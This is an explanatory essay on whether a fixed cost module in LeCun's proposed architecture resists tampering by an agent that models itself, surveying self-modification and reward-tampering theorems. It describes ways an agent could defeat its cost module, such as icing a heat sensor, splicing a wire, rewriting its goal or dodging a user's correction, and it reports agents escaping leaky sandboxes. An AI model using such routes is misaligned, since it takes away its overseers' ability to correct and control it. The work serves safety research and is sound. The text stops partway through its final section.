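# Whether a fixed, non-trainable cost module is safe from tampering by an agent that models itself

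## The fixed cost module and the claim that it keeps control

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions. Many designs base the choice on a single number that stands in for what the designers want. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, that number is a reward, and a component called the reward function returns a high value when things go well. Other designs use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep it low. With either design, an agent might get a good number by acting on the mechanism that produces it instead of doing the intended task. Researchers call this wireheading, although they disagree about exactly which cases the word covers.

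In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposes an agent whose cost comes from a hard-wired module that training never changes. He says this keeps the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. It is much less clear that the module would still control an agent that had learned how its own machinery works. To such an agent, the cost module is one more object in the world, and the agent can predict what would happen if someone cut the module's wires.

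### The architecture in one robot

Suppose a legged robot carries castings across a foundry. Its perception module estimates the current state of the world from camera images and sensor readings, including how hot its legs are and how much charge its battery holds. Its world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, for instance that two more steps towards the furnace will heat the legs by thirty degrees. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The intrinsic cost module turns a state into one number, which is high when the legs overheat or the battery runs down and low when the robot stands upright with a full charge. The critic, which is trained, predicts future intrinsic cost, so the robot can tell that a low battery at noon will lead to a high cost later without simulating the whole afternoon. A short-term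 memory stores states with their costs, and the critic learns from these records. The configurator, also trained, sets up the other modules for each task.

Planning runs as a loop. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states s[1], s[2], …, s[T] that would follow, and the cost module scores each of them. The total is

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

The planner adjusts the sequence to lower F and repeats this until the search converges. It then carries out the first action or the first few, observes the world again and starts over. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost and use that to guide its search.

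The cost of a state has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's forecast. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s).

LeCun suggests several kinds of drives, which might measure heat, low charge, or the pain of people nearby. The drives stay the same for the life of the robot, but the configurator, which is trained, sets the weights u that determine how much each drive counts at a given moment.

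The robot also has a quicker way to act. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a policy module chooses an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost. The module learns to do this by imitating the results of full planning, which LeCun calls Mode-2.

### The claim and the best case for it

LeCun makes the claim about control in one sentence of the paper. He writes that the intrinsic cost module "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)" to prevent behavioural collapse and an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

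LeCun does not define behavioural collapse, but he plausibly means something like collapse elsewhere in machine learning, where a network finds a trivial way to satisfy its training objective. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses one such case, in which a network that should summarise its input can make the summary perfectly predictable by ignoring the input and always producing the same output. A trainable cost module could fail in a similar way. If training could adjust the module to lower the average cost, the easiest adjustment would be to return a low number for everything, including burning legs. Freezing the module prevents that adjustment, and LeCun is surely right on this narrow point.

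The design has other advantages. A designer who writes down an objective does not have to foresee every situation, because the robot can find new actions when the floor is wet or someone has blocked the usual path, where a preprogrammed routine would fail. The robot also examines its actions before taking them, so it can simulate a step into the furnace and learn that it would be a mistake without taking it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun complained in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of what they do, and that acting in this way "might be dangerous". Finally, the robot's drives are in its cost module, which an engineer could read and expect to find unchanged a year later. In a large language model, a system trained to predict text, whatever serves as a goal depends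 on the prompt and on past training, and no engineer can point to the component that holds it.

LeCun's later statements are broader. The title slide of his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes systems that "are steerable and safe". In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he spoke of systems "controllable and safe by design", which he contrasted with fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to correct language models. When Geoffrey Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, LeCun replied that he had long wanted to "hardwire the architecture" so that AI systems could act only towards the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails (remarks reproduced by Crest Africa).

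LeCun's fullest recent statement of the claim comes from a public conversation in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said the system he has in mind "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and he called the result "an architecture that would be safe by construction". In the same answer he granted that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible, and he compared the eventual risk with the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up. AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, advertises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". On 12 October 2026, he told reporters in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building a jet, according to Park's Korean-language report,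 *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (2026).

The comparison with aircraft needs some care because jetliners are safe, as LeCun pointed out, only after engineers spent decades refining them. His 2022 paper describes itself as a position paper and reports no trials of a complete agent. "Safe by construction" is also a conditional claim. It means that the agent will pursue whatever its cost module favours, but not that the module contains a good cost or will stay in charge.

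Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on what the cost module contains. He argues that drives such as hunger and curiosity would give an agent reasons to seek power and resist control, and that nobody yet knows what code would make it kind. This objection is serious but separate from tampering, since either problem would remain if the other were solved.

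### Three meanings of "fixed"

"Immutable" sounds absolute, yet an engineer could mean at least three different things by it.

In the weakest sense, "fixed" means that the training algorithm does not update the module. In practice, a programmer freezes part of a network by setting the training routine to skip certain numbers. Those numbers are usually still stored in ordinary memory, where any program with write permission can change them.

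An engineer might instead mean that no software can write to the module. The robot's manufacturer could burn the cost function into a read-only chip so that no bug, hacker, or code on the robot could overwrite it. But a robot with hands and a screwdriver could still replace the chip, or persuade a technician to do it.

Taken literally, "immutable" means that nothing can alter the module. It is hard to see how any physical device could fully meet that standard. Engineers can instead isolate the module with physical or software barriers that make it harder for the rest of the agent to reach.

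LeCun glosses "hard-wired" as "immutable, non trainable", as if the two words meant the same thing, but a module can be non-trainable without being immutable. "Non-trainable" means only that training will not change the module. A program might still be able to overwrite it, or someone might be able to alter the hardware, so an agent that set out to change its cost module would not need to use training. LeCun's parenthesis about external modifications shows that he wanted more than this, but he states the requirement without explaining how to meet it. Byrnes gathered all the specific details about the module in the paper, and none of those passages describes a lock, a read-only chip or a check that would detect a change. The paper is a sketch, though, and it does not specify hardware for the other modules either.

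### How much an agent can know about itself

Whether this gap matters depends largely on what the agent's world model contains. In many systems, it doesn't include the agent itself. A chess program, for example, predicts board positions but not the state of the computer running it, so no sequence of moves it can consider includes a change to its scoring function.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006) describes a four-legged robot, built by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, that learned a model of its own body. The robot started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It moved its motors, recorded its sensor readings, and built several competing models of its shape, then chose further movements that would help tell the models apart. It used the best model to find a way to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the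 model and found a different gait. It had literally learned a model of itself, but the model covered only its limbs and joints, not the computer that did the modelling. LeCun's robot would need at least a model of its body, because some of its drives measure the forces on its frame and the charge in its battery.

A self-modelling agent in the full sense has a world model that includes its processors and its cost module, so it can predict what altering them would do. The model does not have to be complete. An agent that had learned only that its cost reading falls to zero when a certain cable comes loose could plan to loosen the cable without knowing what happens in the chip at the other end.

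Nothing in LeCun's design prevents the agent from modeling its own hardware. He proposes a single, configurable world model that learns mostly by observation and shares what it has learned across tasks. A robot that can predict what a wrench does to a gearbox has most of what it needs to predict what a wrench does to its own casing. Whether it would make that second prediction presumably depends on its experience, and a robot that had watched technicians service an identical machine would be much better prepared to make it.

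### Four ways for the module to lose control

Suppose the foundry robot has such a model. Its intrinsic cost module could stop governing its behaviour in any of these ways:

1. The robot, or someone acting for it, rewrites the module, for example by raising the temperature at which the heat drive begins to register a cost.
2. Something replaces the module's output. The module computes a high cost correctly, and a spliced wire or an altered line of code delivers a zero to the planner.
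3. Something falsifies the module's inputs. The robot packs ice around the heat sensor in its leg, and the module, in perfect working order, returns a low cost while the leg burns.
4. The planner stops consulting the module, which goes on producing numbers that no longer affect anything.

Function tampering means changing the module's code, stored values or output. Input tampering means leaving the module intact but feeding it false information. Neither term quite fits a planner that ignores the module. Even a module that nothing could alter would be protected only against rewriting, because the wire, the sensor and the planner all lie outside it.

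Falsified inputs are a particular difficulty for LeCun's design because the cost module receives the state of the world only through the perception module or the world model, both of which learn. Byrnes gives an example in which engineers ask people to rate frames of video for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain, or praising the robot. The engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module as a drive towards kindness. The robot may then find that films of happy people lower its cost, begin to make such films, and discover that certain odd textures produce far better scores than any real person could, all without any change to the frozen network. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and making networks robust against them is an unsolved problem.

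This is a thought experiment, and Byrnes says he is guessing at how LeCun would build the drive. A heat drive that reads a thermometer would have no textures to exploit. But LeCun also wants the module to respond to human joy and pain, which no simple sensor measures, so some learned network seems hard to avoid.

A planner might stop consulting the cost module, and the design already lets the robot act without it in Mode-1. This is usually harmless because the policy module learned its habits from plans that the cost module had scored. But if the conditions that justified a habit change, the robot may keep acting in a way that fresh planning would reject.

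### Whether it could and whether it would

Whether the agent could take each of these four routes and whether it would choose to are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. The agent's ability to take a route depends on its knowledge and access, including whether its world model covers the sensor, whether its arm can reach it, and whether the software permissions allow the change. Whether it would then choose that route depends on how its planner scores the plan.

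In the ice example, the world model predicts that the leg will keep heating while the sensor reads cool. Under current-objective evaluation, the planner judges this future by the objective the robot has now, applied to the leg itself, and rates the plan poorly because a burning leg is bad whatever the sensor shows. Under future-objective evaluation, the planner judges it by whatever objective or reading the robot will have then, and rates the plan highly because the reading will be low. The two robots could have identical cost modules, so fixing the module doesn't determine which of them will use the ice.

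Byrnes allows for this difference. He imagines an agent whose social drives would be best satisfied by keeping people drugged and grateful. He adds that it does not immediately follow that the agent would try to do this, for much the same reason that he is not trying to get heroin himself.

LeCun's remarks sometimes address whether an agent would choose to tamper with its cost module and sometimes whether it could. When he says that his system can do nothing but pursue its objective within the guardrails, he is describing what it would choose. His comments on the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are about access. In one of those incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes,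 the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Those agents were not built to his architecture, but the same distinction applies to agents that are. An agent that could reach its cost module might still leave it alone indefinitely, because tampering scores badly by its current objective. If its planner favours tampering, however, it is safe only for as long as the barriers hold.

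## Theorems about agents that can rewrite their own goals

Computer scientists have studied what an agent would do if it could rewrite any part of itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with this ability. It runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone. A utility function scores outcomes much as a reward function does, and the agent tries to make the total high. The program makes a rewrite only after the searcher finds such a proof, and the rewrite may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or even the utility function.

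The condition protects the machine's goal because the machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. An easier goal doesn't qualify just because it is easier. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that the machine should switch now also proves that waiting would be worse.

The Gödel machine still relies on something like a fixed cost module. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, two bits of the machine's memory carry the reward, and he assumes that only inputs from outside can change them. If the machine's own code could set those bits, the machine could presumably prove with ease that setting them raises the expected reward, and would then set them.

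### The argument that agents protect their goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues informally that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that such a system will protect its utility function if it foresees what changing it would lead to. For example, if an agent that loves books let someone give it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now values.

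Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. An agent could have the odd goal of making its stored utility function read zero. It could delete parts of the function that it never expects to use in order to save memory. It could also make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent itself, and then show its code to its rivals so that they believe its threats.

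He also thought wireheading depends on how the designer words the goal. A chess robot whose goal is a high number in its win counter can stop playing and increment the counter, but doing so wouldn't help a robot whose goal is to win games.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument for goal protection into a proof. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy it will use for its next choice. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to any history of actions and observations. The agent chooses the pair with the highest expected utility under its current utility function.

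Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that this agent always keeps its own policy. By definition, that policy makes the best available choice after every observation. Switching to another policy could be strictly better only if the other policy made a better choice after some possible observation, so no other policy is strictly better.

Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program, and that the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement. The second assumption matters because it settles every tie in favour of the current policy. He defends it by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. This defence is reasonable for an agent that notices the effort, but an agent might also change itself by accident.

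### A model in which every action picks a successor

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold however the agent broke ties between equally good actions. Each action in their model has two parts. The first affects the world, like a chess move. The second selects the agent's policy for the next step, either directly or by selecting a utility function that determines the policy. The agent can leave itself unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function. The environment then responds with a percept, which is whatever the agent observes.

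Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. Utility k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later utility counts for less. The most total discounted utility an agent can expect is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. If even this agent leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to change its goal should too.

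What the agent does depends on how it values a two-part action a after a history h. Write h′ for the history once the next percept has arrived, u for the agent's current utility function and u⁺ for the one it selects. Similarly, π is its current policy and π⁺ is the one it selects. V(h′, π) is the value of carrying on from h′ with π in charge, and E is an average over the possible percepts. The researchers compare three formulas:

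- Hedonistic agent: Q(h, a) = E[u⁺(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant agent: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic agent: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π⁺)]

The same formula applies inside V at every later step. The hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have selected by then (future-objective evaluation), while the other two agents apply their current utility function to the whole future (current-objective evaluation).

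An ignorant agent calculates as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it selects now, while a realistic agent takes into account that its successor will choose them. (Later work calls them TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents.) Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still plan with the ignorant formula, so "ignorant" describes the calculation and not necessarily what the agent knows.

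### A chess agent that can change its goal

Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. It receives a reward for legal moves and for wins, and its utility function returns that reward. The agent then discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

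Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent currently earns an average utility of 0.6 per step. After the rewrite, every move would look equally good to it, so it would play carelessly and earn only 0.05 per step by the original standard. With this discount factor, a steady utility of c per step is worth c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c. Counting from the first step after the rewrite would take effect, the three agents value their options like this:

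| Agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite it to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Refuses |

All three agents start with the same utility function, which rewards good chess, but they evaluate a rewrite of that function differently. The hedonistic agent gives the rewrite the highest score because its future self, using the new function, would. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as well as it does now, so the rewrite seems to make no difference. The realistic agent predicts that it would play carelessly after the rewrite and judges that play by its current utility function, so it refuses.

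The ignorant agent's tie is exact only because selecting a successor carries no penalty in the formal model. In the text interface, typing the command would use up a turn, so even an ignorant agent would have a slight reason to make a chess move instead.

### Why the theorems hold

By Theorem 14, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always select the utility function "always 1". Such an agent expects a utility of 1 at every future step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can be worth more because no step can be worth more than 1. The result also holds if the hedonistic formula uses π⁺ instead of π, so correctly predicting its own later behaviour wouldn't keep the agent from making this choice. After the rewrite, the chess agent only has to make sure that nobody restores the old utility function. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would care only about surviving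 to enjoy its empty reward.

Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. If two policies make the same moves and differ only in the successor they select at one point, the agent values them exactly equally, because it predicts the same future moves for both and scores them with the same utility function. It may therefore adopt a terrible successor without expecting any loss. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that damages its own circuitry.

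Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would respond badly to some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so this bad response lowers the successor's expected value. The agent would do strictly better by taking the same action in the world and keeping its first policy, so it rejects the successor. The same argument applies at the next step.

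Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's result because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues observe that Hibbard's proposition would hold even for ignorant agents, which are safe only as long as they happen to break ties the right way. Theorem 16 also allows harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same decisions, and it doesn't require the designer to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

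### Whether rationality alone is enough

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational agent need not be realistic. In their example, Ronya wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On Monday there was no cake for her to refuse, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

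A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and must keep the goal to get one.

The critic seems right about anyone who cares now about what the wall will look like tomorrow. But one can describe an agent that gives no weight to goals it will have dropped, and calling it irrational wouldn't stop anyone from building it. A co-author of the paper says in the same discussion that their argument isn't about hedonistic agents and doesn't predict that AIs will modify themselves. The theorems describe what follows from a particular value formula, so they don't depend on what "rational" means. Whether a real agent protects its goals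 depends on which formula its designers, or its training, gave it.

### What freezing the cost achieves

In this model, freezing the cost means leaving the agent only one utility function to select. "Always 1" is no longer an option, so the failure in Theorem 14 cannot happen. But the designer has only assumed this restriction, and the theorem doesn't show how to enforce it in a physical machine. The assumption also has to cover the number that reaches the planner, because a spliced wire that always delivered a cost of zero would have the same effect as selecting "always 1".

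A frozen cost module does at least give engineers the same evaluator before and after each change to the system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a system that revises its evaluator along with its skills may lose its reference points. Constraints that engineers verified with the old evaluator may also fail under the new one.

The agent can still change its policy, however. If there is only one utility function, then u⁺ and u are the same, and the hedonistic formula becomes identical to the ignorant one. Fixing the utility function therefore removes the agent's reason to seek an easier goal without giving it a reason to avoid a worse policy. It might switch to a crude policy that ignores the cost module, and the formula would show no loss. To get the protection of Theorem 16, the agent must also use the realistic formula's π⁺,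 which means predicting how its modified self would behave.

Self-modelling makes deliberate tampering possible, but it also lets the agent see why it should refrain. An agent that fully understands its own processors can foresee that its altered self would neglect the original goal. Partial understanding may be the most dangerous stage. For example, a robot might have learned that it can loosen a certain cable, but not what its planner would do afterwards.

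### What the good result assumes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A robot that learns by trial and error might discover what a cable does only after pulling it out. They also assume that the agent optimises perfectly.

Theorem 16 also assumes modification-independence, which means that the agent's modifications can affect its utility and the percepts it expects only through its later actions. Two of Omohundro's exceptions violate this assumption. An agent that wants its stored utility function to be zero has a utility that depends on the modification. An agent that adopts a desire for revenge to frighten its rivals expects them to read its code and treat it differently. A physical robot would often violate the assumption too, since opening its own casing takes time, drains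 its battery and may bring a technician. Those effects would mostly discourage tampering, but Theorem 16 as stated would no longer apply.

Theorem 16 also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied environments that can read and rewrite the agent's program. They found that a reinforcement-learning agent in such an environment comes to resemble one whose sole purpose is survival. The theorem does not cover falsified inputs either. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports high rewards without any wins.

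Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent protects the utility function it started with, including any mistakes in it, and will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even though that is how the agent would discover that its world model was wrong.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the problem of resistance by constructing goals that accept updates. Such a goal must not reward changes to itself, so the paper also gives a test for that. The test caps the value of every future in which the goal has changed at what that future would be worth with the goal preserved. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal creates an incentive to tamper. In the chess example, the cap would cut the value of the rewrite to the hedonistic agent from 10 to 6 and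 remove its reason to prefer the rewrite, so that agent had an incentive to tamper. For the realistic agent, the rewrite is worth only 0.5, and the cap changes nothing.

### Small errors that grow

Real agents do not optimise perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that whether an almost perfect agent is almost as safe as a perfect one depends on the kind of imperfection. They use the same model to study an agent that always chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge, and one whose choices can fall slightly short of the best.

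Wrong knowledge is the milder problem. If the agent's utility function or beliefs about the world are slightly inaccurate, or its discount factor is too low, the possible loss has a limit that does not grow with time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 per step can reduce total discounted utility by at most 0.2, and predicted probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.01 can reduce it by at most about 1.65. The agent makes the best choices it can by its own slightly mistaken standard, so it never selects a successor that looks worse by that standard.

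Imperfect choice is more dangerous. Suppose the agent's first choice, which includes its choice of successor, may fall short of the best possible total by up to ε. Theorem 7 of the paper states that the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ when the agent makes its first choice, so a large loss far in the future can have little effect on that choice. In the chess example, with ε set at 0.1, the possible loss grows to about 1 by step 23. By step 40 it could equal the whole 6 that the agent had to gain, because a loss of 6 at step 40 counts as slightly less than 0.1 at the start. When ε is zero, the result reduces to Theorem 16.

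This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent may do better. They also prove that the bound is nearly tight, so exponential growth can't be ruled out under the same assumptions. Heavier discounting makes the growth faster. The loss in discounted utility measured from the first step never exceeds ε, so someone who cared only about that measure would have nothing to worry about. But designers often discount the future to make planning easier, not because they care less about what happens later.

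The result is awkward for a fixed cost module because the agent adopts worse policies even though its utility function never changes. The other half of the paper is more favorable to LeCun's design, since it implies that a small error in a frozen cost would do limited damage if the planner were perfect. But LeCun's planner searches by small adjustments until it settles on a plan, and that plan isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

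### Later theorems about checking self-modifications

An engineer might respond by adding an automatic check that approves or rejects each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if programs may run for an unlimited time, no such check that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, and hiding the check makes such a program harder to write but doesn't make the check reliable.

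The Gödel machine avoids approving bad changes by requiring proof, but Moser and colleagues show that it must then miss infinitely many real improvements. Missing them may be acceptable from a safety point of view. Their theorems leave open what a check that consulted a human could achieve.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that classifies each change as safe or dangerous and is allowed fewer mistakes over time. In the long run, such a gate yields far less benefit than one that verifies changes. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a better score on test data is not enough to justify a change. If the agent keeps enlarging the range of models it can turn itself into, it may no longer have enough data to tell good models from bad ones.

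Moser and colleagues do find a setting in which checking works. When each program has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, the check can test every proposal and reliably find one that scores higher, if one exists. But the guarantee applies only to the time-limited score, which can rise while real performance falls.

The proof uses a chain of programs. In a small version with ten tasks, the first program can solve all of them, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so it scores 0. Each successor solves one more task quickly and gives up on another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. Every update passed the check, and nobody tampered with the check itself.

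A planner that adds up a fixed cost over a limited number of future steps could drift in the same way, because it may miss damage beyond its horizon. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating with a longer limit, which would count the slow successes again and reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the drift could grow if the system proposing the changes adapted to the re-evaluation schedule.

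## Causal analysis of when an agent gains by changing its reward function

Researchers use causal influence diagrams, which map the layout of a machine and its surroundings, to ask whether an agent could gain by changing a particular part, such as its reward function. The theorems about self-modifying agents instead start from a value formula and show which successor the agent would select.

A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximize, and circles are everything else, such as the position of a rock. An arrow into a square marks something the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that the first node may affect the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) proves that an agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from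 the agent's decision to its reward. Otherwise, either the agent can't affect the thing or affecting it doesn't change the reward.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system might gain by stirring up strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead base the reward on the clicks that a separate model of the user's original tastes predicts. The user's actual opinions would then no longer affect the reward, so the system would have no incentive to change them, though its posts might still do so as a side effect.

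A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. The diagram would look the same if this user's clicks had nothing to do with opinions. *Agent Incentives* adds that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is and that they handle causal relationships that change over time poorly. The last limit matters for a robot that can make or learn to use tools, because an arrow that was correctly left out when the engineers drew the diagram may belong there a month later.

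Designers can also use the rule to remove incentives. *MONA* (2025) compares an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with one that considers only the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's approval of it. The ordinary agent's action has a path to reward through every later state, while the other agent has no such paths and so gains nothing by preparing a trick that raises its reward ten steps later. It can still gain by influencing the immediate reward or the approval.

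### Changing one subscript

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule to an agent that can reach its own reward function. Write R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the reward in state Sₜ when the reward function has the settings Θₜ. The settings may change from step to step, either because the agent interferes with them or because the user updates them. At step k, a standard agent tries to make this sum as high as possible, on average, over the remaining steps t = k+1, …, m:

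Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

An action can raise the sum by changing the state of the world, which is what the user wants, or by changing the settings. Claim 1 of the paper is that a standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal (one it pursues as a means to reward) of tampering with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues write "may" because a path alone doesn't establish an incentive. For example, an agent would gain nothing by tampering if its reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

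Their first remedy changes a single subscript:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The agent still predicts future states, but it scores all of them with its current settings. This is current-objective evaluation, which the paper calls current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and traces to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The agent might score better if its current settings were more generous, but no action can change them because they were in place before it acted.

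A truly immutable module would break the same path at a different point, by removing the arrow from the agent's actions to the settings. Under current-RF optimisation that arrow remains, but later settings no longer affect the reward that the agent is maximising, so it would gain no reward by rewriting them. The settings therefore don't need a lock, and Everitt and colleagues doubt that locks will hold against very capable agents. However, the agent must be able to use its reward function to score imagined states, as Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They believe that designers could convert most agents that plan with a world model to current-RF optimisation fairly easily, and that agents without one may be harder to convert.

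A TI-considering agent plans for the fact that later settings of its reward function will still determine how it behaves. Its diagram contains a path from the present action to the next settings, then to the next action, and then to a future state, which the agent scores by its present settings. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). It could still accept an edit if the best behaviour under the new settings was also the best under the old ones.

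A TI-ignoring agent leaves this out of its plans, so its diagram has no path from the next settings to the reward. By Claim 3, under two of the three assumptions, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence those settings at all. Neither claim rules out an agent feeding its reward function false information, which the paper treats separately.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the claims with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The reward at each step is

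Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each Θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. Stepping on that tile flips the sign of that Θ. When the agent visits the tile where the user stands, the user sets the Θ for diamonds to +1 and the Θ for rocks to −1. The grid starts with the wrong settings, which reward rocks.

Everitt and colleagues count both stepping on the setting tiles and walking around the user to avoid the correction as tampering here. Nobody could tell this from an ordinary description of the grid, where both are just moves. Somebody has to specify which tiles represent the reward function and how the user expects it to be updated.

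Suppose that the grid has one diamond, two rocks, and room for all of them in the goal area. Once each agent has finished moving things, its reward per step depends on whose settings do the scoring:

| Agent | What it gathers | Settings then in force | Initial settings | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | The diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

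The standard agent changes the diamond setting to +1, so that both settings are +1, and collects everything. It judges the result by the settings in force at the time, and the most reward it can get is 3.

The TI-considering agent judges the same options by its initial settings. If it flipped the diamond setting, it would later gather everything, which is worth only 1 by those settings. If it visited the user, it would later gather the diamond, which is worth −1. So it avoids both the user and the setting tiles and gathers rocks.

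The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather rocks whatever happens to the settings, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It walks past the user, receives the correction, then plans with the new settings and gathers the diamond.

The TI-ignoring agent does best for the user, partly because of the grid's layout. It wouldn't take a detour to get a correction or to avoid a setting tile on its shortest route. The TI-considering agent does worst only because its first settings were wrong. The earlier article by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter uses a grid that rewards diamonds from the start, so an agent that protected its settings there would be protecting what the user wanted.

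### Whether a physical module meets the assumptions

Theorem 16 requires modification-independence, which Everitt and colleagues split into three assumptions: the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. They say these assumptions would be easy to miss without a diagram and that many real settings may not fully satisfy them. A cost module in a robot is a good test of the assumptions because it is a physical object.

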